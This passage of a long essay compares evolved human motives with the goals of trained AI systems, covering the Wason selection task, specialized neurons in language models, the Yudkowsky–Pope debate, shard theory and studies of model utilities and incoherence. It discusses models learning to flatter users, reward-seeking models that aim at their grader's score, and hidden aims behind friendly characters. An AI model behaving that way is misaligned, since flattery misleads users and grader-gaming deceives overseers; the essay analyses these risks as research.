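The price of computation has kept falling, but neurons need about the same amount of energy in every generation, and the human brain already uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Sutton also grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", and an animal that starves this winter can't benefit from a method that would work better later. His lesson is therefore a poor guide to what natural selection would have produced, though it refutes the idea that a general method must perform worse than a specialized one.

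Many of the winning systems were also specialists in the sense that each was built or trained for a single task. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, had special chess hardware and could do nothing else, and AlphaZero used a separately trained network for each game. Sutton's lesson is about whether specialized knowledge should come from the engineer or from search and learning. It doesn't rule out that a general learner does best by becoming specialized.

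### Specialized neurons in language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*) tested whether language models become specialized in this way by giving 46 tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They sorted the tasks into four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

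Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers ran both versions through the model and gave every neuron a score:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × slope,

where the slope is how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron were slightly more active. Suppose a neuron's activity is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its slope is 0.2. Its score is then 0.3. A neuron that responds to plurals but has no effect on the choice of verb has a slope of zero, so its score is zero too. This method, called attribution patching, estimates the importance of all the neurons at once, without the need to alter each one separately.

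For each task, Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1 percent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. With lists of 2,000 neurons, that would be about 457 and 117 shared neurons, respectively. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

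A high score is only an estimate of a neuron's importance, so the researchers also changed the neurons' activity directly. For example, they might take the neurons most important for addition and ask the model to divide 666 by 18, while giving those neurons the activity they would have had for 486 divided by 18. If division depends on the same neurons, the model should make more mistakes. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

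| Domain (number of tasks) | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss of accuracy within the domain | Loss of accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (8) | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning (20) | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning (9) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

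In a demonstration with one model, the researchers switched off a larger set of neurons and asked it how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes when its language neurons were off, and it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when its physical-reasoning neurons were off.

The separation is far from complete. Two random lists of 2,000 neurons from a model with two million would share about two, so even 117 shared neurons is far more than expected by chance. The contrast also shrinks when less important neurons are included. With the top 5 percent, the overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent across them. For social reasoning, the domain that matters most to evolutionary psychologists, the difference in lost accuracy was not statistically significant. Feeding neurons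 misleading activity also does more harm than removing them. When Han and colleagues set formal-reasoning neurons to zero in one model, accuracy on other formal tasks fell by only about 6 points, compared with 33 when they fed the neurons misleading activity.

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could make their neurons overlap. Han and colleagues found that the similarity of the tasks' texts recovered the four domains much less well than the neurons did. They also tested GPT-2, which could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. Its language neurons were separate from the rest, but its neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. They conclude that the separation depends on being able to do the tasks. But GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models, so size may be part of the explanation.

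Brains may have specialized regions because using only a few neurons at a time saves energy. A language model gains nothing from that saving, so Han and colleagues suggest that specialization prevents interference. If the same neurons did arithmetic and judged people's feelings, learning more about one could damage the other. They did not test this explanation, but it is close to Cosmides and Tooby's argument that different jobs call for different mechanisms. The results support that argument as a claim about good design. They also show that a general learning procedure can produce the design starting from random weights, so evolution did not have to supply it in advance.

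### The Wason selection task

Evolutionary psychologists have often cited the Wason selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966, as evidence for a specialized mechanism in human reasoning. In the standard version, four cards show A, B, 2 and 5. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is "If there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other", and participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test it.

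The answer is A and 5. If the A has anything but a 2 behind it, or the 5 has an A behind it, the rule is false. Turning over the 2 is useless, because the rule doesn't say what must be behind a 2. *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) reports that more than 80 percent of people get standard versions like this one wrong, and that many choose the A and the 2.

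Most people do better if they imagine being a police officer who has to enforce the rule "If a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 18". More than half correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. This rule has the same logic as the rule about letters, but it is deontic, meaning that it says what people must or may do, whereas the rule about letters only describes the cards.

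Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, set out to explain the difference. Drinking laws are familiar, so people might just be remembering cases of underage drinking. To test this, she invented rules that nobody could have met before. Under one of them, the men of a tribe had to have a facial tattoo to eat cassava root, which was described as an aphrodisiac.

| Letters and numbers | Drinking law | Cassava root | Turn it over? |
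|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drinking beer | Eating cassava root | Yes |
| B | Drinking Coke | Eating molo nuts | No |
| 2 | 24 years old | Has a tattoo | No |
| 5 | 16 years old | Has no tattoo | Yes |

Most people solved the cassava problem, and Cosmides argued that this was because its rule is a social contract, in which someone may take a benefit only if they meet a requirement. The two correct cards are the two possible cheaters, the man who is eating the root and the man without a tattoo. She concluded that people lack a general ability to test rules of this kind but have a specialized, evolved ability to catch cheaters. Cooperation could hardly have lasted among human ancestors if cheaters had gone unnoticed. *Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task* (1993) reports experiments with 760 people. The first experiment confirmed that social contracts make the task easier.

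The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already proposed a different explanation, in which people reason about permission with a specialized schema that they build by general learning from the many rules they meet in life. Cosmides reports several experiments that favor her theory of social contracts over theirs. But she writes that her experiments do not test how the specialized mechanism develops. She bases her claim that it is innate on other grounds, including the arguments against general learning.

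Sperber and Girotto doubt that the task measures reasoning. They think people understand the instructions, notice which cards seem relevant, and choose those. If so, it should be possible to make the task easy without a social contract. In one version, a prince claims that everyone of working age in his country has a job, and people choose which of four citizens to check to test his claim. The claim is purely descriptive, but 70 percent correctly chose the person of working age and the person without a job. Unemployment is a familiar idea, and the prince is obviously denying that it exists. When he claimed instead that everyone over 65 is without a job, only 25 percent chose correctly.

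They also describe an experiment that made a deontic rule hard to check. The rule required travelers to East Africa to have a cholera vaccination. When people had to check whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed it, 62 percent chose the right cards. In another version, the rule was no longer in force, and people had to check whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway. Only 15 percent chose the logically correct cards, and 71 percent chose the cards for the traveler to East Africa and the vaccinated person.

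Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that a specialized mechanism should override a more general one when both apply. General comprehension could then explain the prince's claim, while a mechanism for social contracts explains the cassava root. They also proposed a separate system for managing hazards, which could cover rules like the one about cholera. This position is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a new mechanism can account for each new kind of rule that people handle well. Sperber and Girotto accept evolved modules and attribute their own results to one for understanding what speakers mean. They conclude that the selection task has not yet tested whether people have a cheater detector.

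### Language models and the four cards

Language models also do better on the task with some subjects than with others. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports this for the selection task and two other tests of logic. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), later studies found similar effects across various rules of inference, but the causes are still poorly understood.

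For *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) wrote 80 deontic problems, with rules such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and 80 descriptive ones about things like letters and numbers. They counted an answer as correct only if it named both right cards and no others. All nine models did better on the deontic rules, by 5 to 45 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt. One version of Qwen 3 solved 97.5 percent of the deontic problems and 52.5 percent of the descriptive ones.

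Some of the models' mistakes also resembled human ones. People show matching bias, a tendency to pick the cards that a rule mentions, even if the rule says "not". Llama 3.3 always chose the card that could reveal a broken requirement when the deontic rule mentioned what was on it, but only 47.5 percent of the time when it didn't.

It is unclear whether the word "must" made the difference, because the deontic rules made sense and the descriptive ones linked things arbitrarily. People can find a sensible descriptive rule easy, as Sperber and Girotto's prince example shows. A fairer comparison would include equally sensible rules of both kinds. The best models were much better than people at the arbitrary rules. OpenAI's larger open model solved 70 percent of them, while fewer than 10 percent of people solve the classic version, according to Abe and colleagues.

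Even so, these results weaken the inference from the selection task to an innate cheater detector. A network that starts with random weights can learn to handle rules about duties better than rules about letters, so this pattern alone is not evidence of an innate mechanism. Cosmides and Tooby could answer that the models learned from text by people who have a cheater detector, but children also learn from such people and could acquire the pattern the same way.

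### Whether modules have to be innate

Discussing Kaj Sotala's doubts about a cheater-detection module, Steven Byrnes pointed out that the dispute is about what the genome builds, not about whether the trained brain is modular. One view is that the genome builds a single large learning algorithm, and the other is that it builds separate algorithms for intuitive physics, biology and social relations, each with some learning of its own. Byrnes complained that supporters of the second view tend to gloss over how that learning works.

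A specialized mechanism in an adult is compatible with both views, so finding one doesn't show that it is innate. Another participant suggested that a small innate bias, such as an inclination to attend to faces, may lead babies to take in so much social information that they can develop a cheater detector through general learning.

Jacob Cannell developed the first view into the universal-learning-machine hypothesis, which holds that all the significant procedures of adult thought are learned. Only the learning machinery, a system of rewards, a rough layout of the brain and a small library of simple circuits are innate. Cannell's main evidence is that parts of the cortex can take on new functions. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported rerouting nerves from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound, which then developed features typical of visual cortex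 and allowed the animals to see. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and scans show that they process the echoes largely in what is normally visual cortex.

Critics objected that the rewired regions don't work as well as the normal ones, and that the normal ones were still there and might have helped. They also asked why damage to a particular region can cause a lasting and specific disability, such as being unable to recognize faces, if any part of the cortex can learn anything. Cannell replied that damage to a region also destroys whatever it has learned, and that many people recover functions after a stroke by slowly relearning them. This explains why acquired damage causes such specific disabilities, but it is less convincing for people whose brains developed abnormally before birth, since another region could have taken over during childhood.

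Another objection is that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and even in different species. Cannell attributes much of this to location, since the visual cortex receives input from the eyes and the auditory cortex from the ears. Han and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that learning can produce a consistent organization, because much the same tasks shared neurons in all six of their models, which came from four families. But this doesn't explain why a region far from the senses ends up in the same place in everyone.

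Some young mammals can also do complicated things almost as soon as they are born. A zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of birth has had no time to learn how from experience. Cannell's library of simple circuits might explain such cases, but the more it has to explain, the closer the hypothesis comes to the one it was meant to replace. The timing is evidence that the ability is innate, and that evidence would be just as strong if the zebra's brain had no modules.

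## From many evolved motives to the goals of trained systems

Language models may have specialized neurons for social reasoning, but a specialized ability is not a motive. A system that recognizes people's feelings well could use that ability to comfort them or to cheat them. Cosmides and Tooby's arguments are strongest on motives, and their explanation of why people have so many has become part of a dispute about what goals AI systems will have.

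### How organisms carry out adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides call organisms "adaptation-executers". They reject the idea that animals are trying to spread their genes, even though natural selection favors whatever does so. An animal acts on the mechanisms it inherited, which exist because they worked for its ancestors, and natural selection cannot adjust its behavior to its present situation. To explain why a woman salts her eggs, someone who thinks people pursue fitness would ask how the salt helps her reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism gives people a taste for salt, and how it suited people's needs in the Pleistocene. Some mechanisms do have goals, such as keeping warm or protecting an infant, but Tooby and Cosmides think that surely none has the goal of maximizing fitness.

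Evolved motives and the pursuit of fitness can lead to different behavior when the environment changes. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, give the example of the kibbutz, where an aversion that normally prevents incest seems to have put people off unrelated partners. Someone who pursued fitness would have ignored the aversion, knowing that these partners were not relatives. Tooby and Cosmides think that even in a new situation, a person "meets the present only as a version of the past". In their view, emotions sort each new situation into a type that ancestors often faced and set off a response suited to that type.

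A system that only executes instructions can still pursue a goal, as a chess program does when it plays to win. Its instructions score positions by how good they are for winning, including positions that nobody has seen before. Nothing in a human mind seems to score actions in the same way by how many copies of genes they produce, which is why people can use condoms without feeling that preventing conception defeats the purpose of sex.

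### Why one criterion produced many motives

Tooby and Cosmides think a goal like "have as many offspring as possible" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. Eliezer Yudkowsky disagrees in the early essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, arguing that a creature that wanted only to reproduce would not need hunger as a separate motive, because it would eat once it understood that starving animals leave no offspring.

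Yudkowsky argues that humans have many separate motives, which he calls "a thousand shards of desire", rather than the single goal of reproductive fitness, because learning from rewards evolved before planning. For millions of years before any animal could reason about remote consequences, animals learned from immediate rewards, such as the taste of fat. When human ancestors began to plan, it was much easier for evolution to make planning serve these existing rewards than to replace them all with one goal. The concept of natural selection is less than two centuries old.

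Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument using squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to reproduce would need to understand winter, food and mating. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before their brains were capable of such planning, so squirrels have an urge to hide nuts instead. Such urges can be crude. A few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70 percent of the nuts they hide. Beavers plug holes where they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that people have made silent.

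These motives could not have come from observation alone. Tooby and Cosmides borrow the philosopher David Hume's point that no one can work out what to do from facts alone. A mother would care for a baby, a predator would eat it, and a louse would live on it, even if all three perceived it accurately.

The two explanations of why people don't pursue fitness have different implications for AI. If the reason is that no creature can represent fitness as a goal, then an AI system that can represent what its training rewards may come to pursue that. If the reason is that people's drives evolved before people could understand fitness, then it matters whether an AI system acquires crude drives before it understands its training.

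### From natural selection to AI training

Yudkowsky has long used human evolution as a warning about AI, and the book with Soares makes it a central argument. It can be set out as follows:

1. Natural selection favors designs by a single criterion, fitness.
2. It produced creatures with many motives, none of which is to maximize fitness.
3. Training also strengthens whatever scores well by some criterion.
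4. Training resembles natural selection in the respects that explain the second step.
5. So a trained system will probably have motives other than its training criterion, and perhaps many of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this has already begun. Developers rewarded models for answers that users liked, and the models seem to have acquired an urge to flatter instead of a wish to help. This urge is much like the squirrel's urge to hide nuts, and it operates even when flattery worsens a user's delusions.

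The conclusion combines a claim about how many aims a system has with a claim about whether its developers intended them. These claims are independent, since a system might have a single unintended aim or many tendencies that its developers wanted. The third step also needs a qualification, because post-training uses several criteria. Meta, for example, rewarded Llama 2 for safety on some requests and for helpfulness on others. The use of several criteria is a reason to expect varied tendencies even if the comparison with evolution fails.

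### Where the comparison fails

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, says that natural selection and gradient descent act on different things. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope distinguishes three levels in any learner:

| What the level does | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
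| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activity of the network |

Natural selection changes the first level, while gradient descent changes the second. Evolution could therefore influence what people want only by shaping a learner and its rewards. Pope compares this to trying to steer a plane to a particular airport only by changing the shape of its body before takeoff.

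The two processes also differ in how often they give feedback. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain that changes only twice a second will make more than a billion changes in 20 years. Evolution then makes one small adjustment to the population's mix of genes, and death erases whatever the person learned but did not pass on. A network in pretraining gets feedback on every token, but rewards in post-training can be much rarer. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and code before a test returns a single result. If the code passes, training may also strengthen habits that had nothing to do with the success. The contrast with evolution is therefore weakest in post-training, where developers try to shape a model's motives.

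Yudkowsky often uses ice cream as an example of a motive that evolution produced by accident, since nothing so sweet and fatty existed when human tastes evolved. Pope replies that people come to want more ice cream because their innate circuits reward them for eating it. He sees a person alive today as a new learner with different experiences, rather than a hunter-gatherer who has moved to a new environment. He concludes that AI developers should simply avoid rewarding bad actions, but admits that this can be hard because they often use learned reward models whose details they don't know.

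Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, agree that gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution, and they think upbringing works quite predictably. For example, a child whose whole society considers lending money at interest immoral will almost certainly grow up to think so too. But this example is about a moral opinion, and the Taiwanese families who raised a girl to marry their son had much less success in shaping desire.

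Pope is right that human evolution is not a case of one trained system changing its behavior in a new setting, but this doesn't show that trained systems will keep the aims their developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, mentions a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Training had changed this program directly rather than through a genome.

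Training can respond only to what a system does during training. Suppose people rate 1,000 answers, and a network could learn either to help users or to please them. Both tendencies would lead to the same answer in 980 cases, and in the other 20 the raters prefer the flattering answer. Helping then earns 980 good ratings and pleasing earns 1,000, so training that followed the ratings more precisely would only push the network further toward pleasing users instead of helping them. If the two tendencies always led to the same answers, the ratings would favor neither, and what the network learned would depend on its inductive bias.

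Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the genome makes a difference, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* they draw the opposite lesson to Pope's. They argue that the human genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is advantageous, so evolution found a simpler way to make some people look honest, which was to make them sincerely care about honesty. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network, so the network can store a vast number of separate patterns for what to say to whom, and a sincere motive is less necessary. This is speculation, but it is a good reason to doubt that finer control automatically produces better motives, since finer control also leaves room for more exceptions.

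### Models that know what their training rewards

Early humans had no concept of fitness, so evolution could not attach a reward to it. A language model learns about reward models, ratings and software tests during pretraining, before it receives most of its post-training rewards. This reverses the order that Yudkowsky describes in evolution, where the rewards came before the concepts.

This could make the intended goals easier to learn, since, as Pope points out, a model will also have a concept of human values. But it also lets a model aim at the training criterion itself, which no early human could do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking* uses the term "reward-seeker" for a model that aims for a high score from its automated grader instead of the behavior its designers wanted.

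Knowing about the criterion that shaped them doesn't make people pursue it. For example, people who learn about natural selection still use condoms. But they usually learn about it after their main motives have formed, and nobody rewards them for acting on it. A model that works out what its grader rewards may score higher as a result, and training then reinforces the reasoning that led to the higher score. People's indifference to fitness is therefore weak evidence that a model will be indifferent to its score.

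Pope concludes that human evolution tells us nothing about whether AI systems will share our values. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that his standard is so strict that it would rule out most arguments from analogy, since the mechanisms never match exactly. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* suggests a closer comparison. Breeders, like developers, decide which traits to favor and can change their minds when they dislike the result, although, like evolution, they can act only through genes.

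Humans are a counterexample to the idea that optimizing a system for something must make the system want it. But the human case is a poor guide to how often AI training will produce the same mismatch.

### Three hypotheses about what training produces

A trained system might have a unified goal, a collection of specialized dispositions, or a learned character that is coherent within one context but that another context can replace. In simplified form, the system chooses the action *a* that gives the highest value of one of these:

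- unified goal: *U*(*a*)
- specialized dispositions: *w*<sub>1</sub>(*s*)*v*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>(*s*)*v*<sub>2</sub>(*a*) + …
- switchable character: *U*<sub>*c*</sub>(*a*)

*U* measures how well an action serves the system's one goal. Each *v* is what a single disposition favors, such as flattery or accuracy, and its weight *w* depends on the situation *s*. In the last formula, *c* is the character that the context has called up. (A real disposition may be a mere habit that doesn't weigh anything.)

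Suppose that a model gives flattery a weight of 0.6 and accuracy a weight of 0.4 in personal conversations, but gives flattery 0.2 and accuracy 0.8 when it reviews code. If it can give either an accurate answer or one that is flattering to the same degree, it will give the flattering answer in a personal conversation and the accurate one in a code review. The model doesn't need an overall aim that connects the two choices.

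The hypotheses differ most in their predictions about unfamiliar situations. For example, developers might train a model to write code that passes tests and to give answers that users like, then put it in charge of a warehouse, where there are no tests and nobody rates it.

| Hypothesis | In the warehouse | If told to play a ruthless trader |
|---|---|---|
| Unified goal | Finds new ways to reach the same end | Changes its manner but still works toward that end |
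| Specialized dispositions | Treats each task like the most similar one from training | Changes only the tendencies that the new words trigger |
| Switchable character | Acts as its usual character would in a warehouse | Changes its honesty, aims and manner together |

The second row resembles Tooby and Cosmides's account of emotions, in which people respond to a new situation as if it were a version of an old one.

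When the context *c* is fixed, a unified goal and a coherent character can look exactly alike. Changing the context helps to tell them apart, but varied behavior doesn't rule out a unified goal, since a person who wants only to be rich may be charming at dinner and ruthless at work.

### Predicting a character and becoming one

Pretraining is the main reason to take the third hypothesis seriously. To predict text by millions of authors, a network has to continue each text as its author would. Pope argues that such a model predicts text without wanting to, just as water flows downhill without looking for ways to get lower. If a model is told in a prompt that it can influence which texts it will later train on, it chooses as the AI or person described in the prompt would, rather than simply picking the texts that are easiest to predict.

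Yudkowsky and Soares answer that predicting a character is different from becoming one, since a person can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk. A model that produces friendly replies might therefore not be friendly. That is true, but the model could also have no further aim behind the characters it produces. Anyone who claims that it has a hidden aim needs separate evidence, such as a preference that persists when the character changes.

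Barnett and colleagues point out that the failures Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to alien drives are all familiar human behaviors, such as flattery, cheating and antisemitism. This fits the idea that models learn characters from human text. It is weaker evidence against the other two hypotheses, because human text could also produce a specialized disposition or even a unified goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares favor something like the second hypothesis for the models of 2024. Their "wild guess" is that Llama 3.1 405B is mostly an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns that overlap and interact. The model has 126 layers, each with about four sequential operations, so it can take only about 500 sequential steps before it produces a token. This limit matters less for current models that write out long chains of reasoning, because each token can feed into later steps. Yudkowsky and Soares also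 expect that a much more capable system would pursue its goals more strategically, but would inherit those goals from the earlier mess of drives.

### One learning procedure, three possible results

None of the three hypotheses follows from the fact that one general procedure trains the whole network, because the rule for changing the weights doesn't contain a motive. AlphaZero learned by gradient descent to prefer moves that lead to a win, which is a unified goal within a board game. Gradient descent can also produce separate dispositions if developers reward different things in different situations, or many characters if the training text has many authors. Any of these systems could be generally competent, since the same knowledge of physics or human psychology can serve one goal, many dispositions or many characters.

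A language model's broad competence isn't evidence that it has a single goal. Having many motives also doesn't show that a system lacks a general learning mechanism, because a single learner can have many motives if it has many innate rewards.

### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed the second hypothesis into a theory of human values in 2022. Their theory, called shard theory, holds that people begin with crude innate rewards and a brain that learns nearly everything else. When a toddler drinks some juice and enjoys it, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the juice. She then becomes more likely to reach for juice when she sees it. As she learns more about the world, the same tendency leads her to walk around the table to get it. Turner and Pope call such a tendency a shard of value. A shard becomes active in situations like those that formed it,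 and they describe an adult's decisions as the result of competition and bargaining among many shards.

On this theory, the toddler wants juice rather than reward. Pope applies the same reasoning to AI and rejects Yudkowsky's test case, an AI that does nothing but duplicate a strawberry down to its cells. No upbringing could give a child that single aim. Training data contain almost no examples of anyone pursuing it but many of people acting on ordinary human values, so Pope expects those values to be much easier to teach.

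Yudkowsky's "shards of desire" are motives that evolution built, whereas the shards in Turner and Pope's shard theory are values that each person learns. Turner has acknowledged that if evolved modularity were broadly true, shard theory would probably not explain most human values. The research on kinship is a problem for the theory, because an innate response to seeing one's mother with a newborn is more specific than the crude rewards the theory assumes.

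Some of this dispute arises because "values" can mean either innate rewards or everything an adult likes. Steven Byrnes, who proposed that the brain has separate systems for learning and for supplying rewards, guesses that describing the innate rewards would take thousands of lines of computer code. Describing everything an adult likes, including one particular river and one particular neighbor, might take millions or billions. Genes could hardly specify that much, but thousands of lines could include much of what Cosmides and Tooby propose.

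If evolved modularity is true of people, they are a poor model for shard theory. The theory could still be right about AI, because a network that starts with random weights has no evolved motives.

### How scattered values might become systematic

A system's motives might also change from one kind to another. In 2023 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, described value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, a person may start with separate convictions about cruelty, poverty and broken promises, then arrive at utilitarianism by deciding that all of them are really about well-being.

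Suppose a model has learned to admit mistakes in its code, to correct users' false beliefs and to say when it is unsure. It could combine these tendencies into a general commitment to honesty or, if raters rewarded all three, into a commitment to doing whatever raters approve of. Both commitments fit the training, but they would lead to different behavior if a rater preferred a comforting lie.

A preference for simplicity would encourage this process, much as it favored phrase-structure grammars in the experiment with Adam's sentences. One broad rule is shorter than many narrow ones. But a simple rule usually conflicts with some of the values it is supposed to summarize, which gives an agent that cares about those values a reason to reject it. Many people who find utilitarianism elegant would still refuse to kill one healthy person so that doctors could use the organs to save five.

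Human history suggests that reasoning about one's aims can leave them far from unified. People have been able to do this for thousands of years, and most still want food, friends, status and the good of their children without ranking them in a fixed order. An AI system's goals might become more unified, because developers can keep training it on tasks that reward consistency, and it has no hunger or pain to keep reviving its older motives.

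## Experiments on whether trained models have unified goals

A system with a unified goal should rank outcomes consistently. If it prefers a cure for malaria to a new opera house, and the opera house to a coffee mug, it should prefer the cure to the mug. The ranking must also guide the system's actions in different situations, which is harder to test.

### Consistent choices between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two events it preferred, in both orders, and used the answers to estimate a utility for each event. They assumed that this utility varies a little from one choice to the next, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

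Φ((*μ*<sub>*x*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>*x*</sub><sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sub>*y*</sub><sup>2</sup>)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the means are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.32, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's utilities from some of its choices. These utilities correctly predicted 92.0 percent of the choices left out of the estimate, compared with 50.3 percent for a program that answered at random. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, became rarer as models grew, and made up less than 1 percent of the sampled triples in the largest models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60 percent of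 the time.

These results favor a unified goal, at least for one kind of question, but the preferences are sensitive to wording. According to the original experiment, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The question omitted the fact that saving one group meant letting the other die. In one replication, the rate was about six to one with the original wording and 1.7 to one when the options included who would die. Mazeika accepts that the models have no single utility function, and says letting them reason first brings the rates much closer to one to one.

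Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. They also found that trivial changes to opinion surveys, such as reversing the order of the answer options, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the original outcomes and used a language model to write three worse and three better versions of each, so that each outcome had seven versions ordered from worst to best. A model that prefers the original to some other outcome should also prefer the improved versions to that other outcome. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each.

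On average, only 59.5 percent of the resulting sequences never fell as the steps improved. This test is strict because one small dip counts as a failure, and most sequences did rise overall. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3 percent of the time. The models therefore have preferences with a clear direction, but not an exact ranking.

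Larger models were not reliably more consistent. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 percent and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3 percent. Reasoning improved the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4. Models were most consistent about saving lives and least consistent about religion and personal freedom, on which people disagree widely. This pattern would make sense if the models had learned their values from many authors without fully reconciling them.

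### Whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer

Even a consistent ranking might have no effect outside the questions used to measure it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first estimated utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries and incident reports, and to translate Chinese into English. They told the models that each task was part of a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in another.

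Other models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models writing the entries could have done better, because the entries they wrote when told to make a strong effort won 76.8 percent of the time against entries written without that instruction.

Models did react to some outcomes. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries written with no sponsor. This looks like a specialized tendency to avoid helping with harmful projects, rather than a general tendency to work for whatever outcome ranks highest. A model might also doubt that the sponsor exists, and then even a strong preference would give it no reason to try harder.

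The ranking may still affect behavior in other ways. *Value Leakage* (2026) argues that a model's own values silently shape its answers, and a preference could bias which option a model recommends without affecting how hard it works. But *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models express in short answers and in long ones, so a ranking based on one-letter answers may poorly predict what a model will write in an essay.

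### Systematic and random error

A model pursuing the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Statisticians separate such mistakes from random ones by dividing error into bias and variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three models answer it many times:

| Answers | Bias<sup>2</sup> | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
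| 6 half the time, 14 half the time | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 12 half the time, 16 half the time | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average, and

error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance.

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but only the first is consistently wrong in the same direction.

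In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the share of error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests the code passed on each attempt.

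The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-average length were about as accurate as shorter ones, but more of their error came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest.

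Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes this, pointing out that a model with very little error can still count as highly incoherent if most of that error is variance, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied, agreeing that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single measure of incoherence combines failures with different causes, which may need different remedies.

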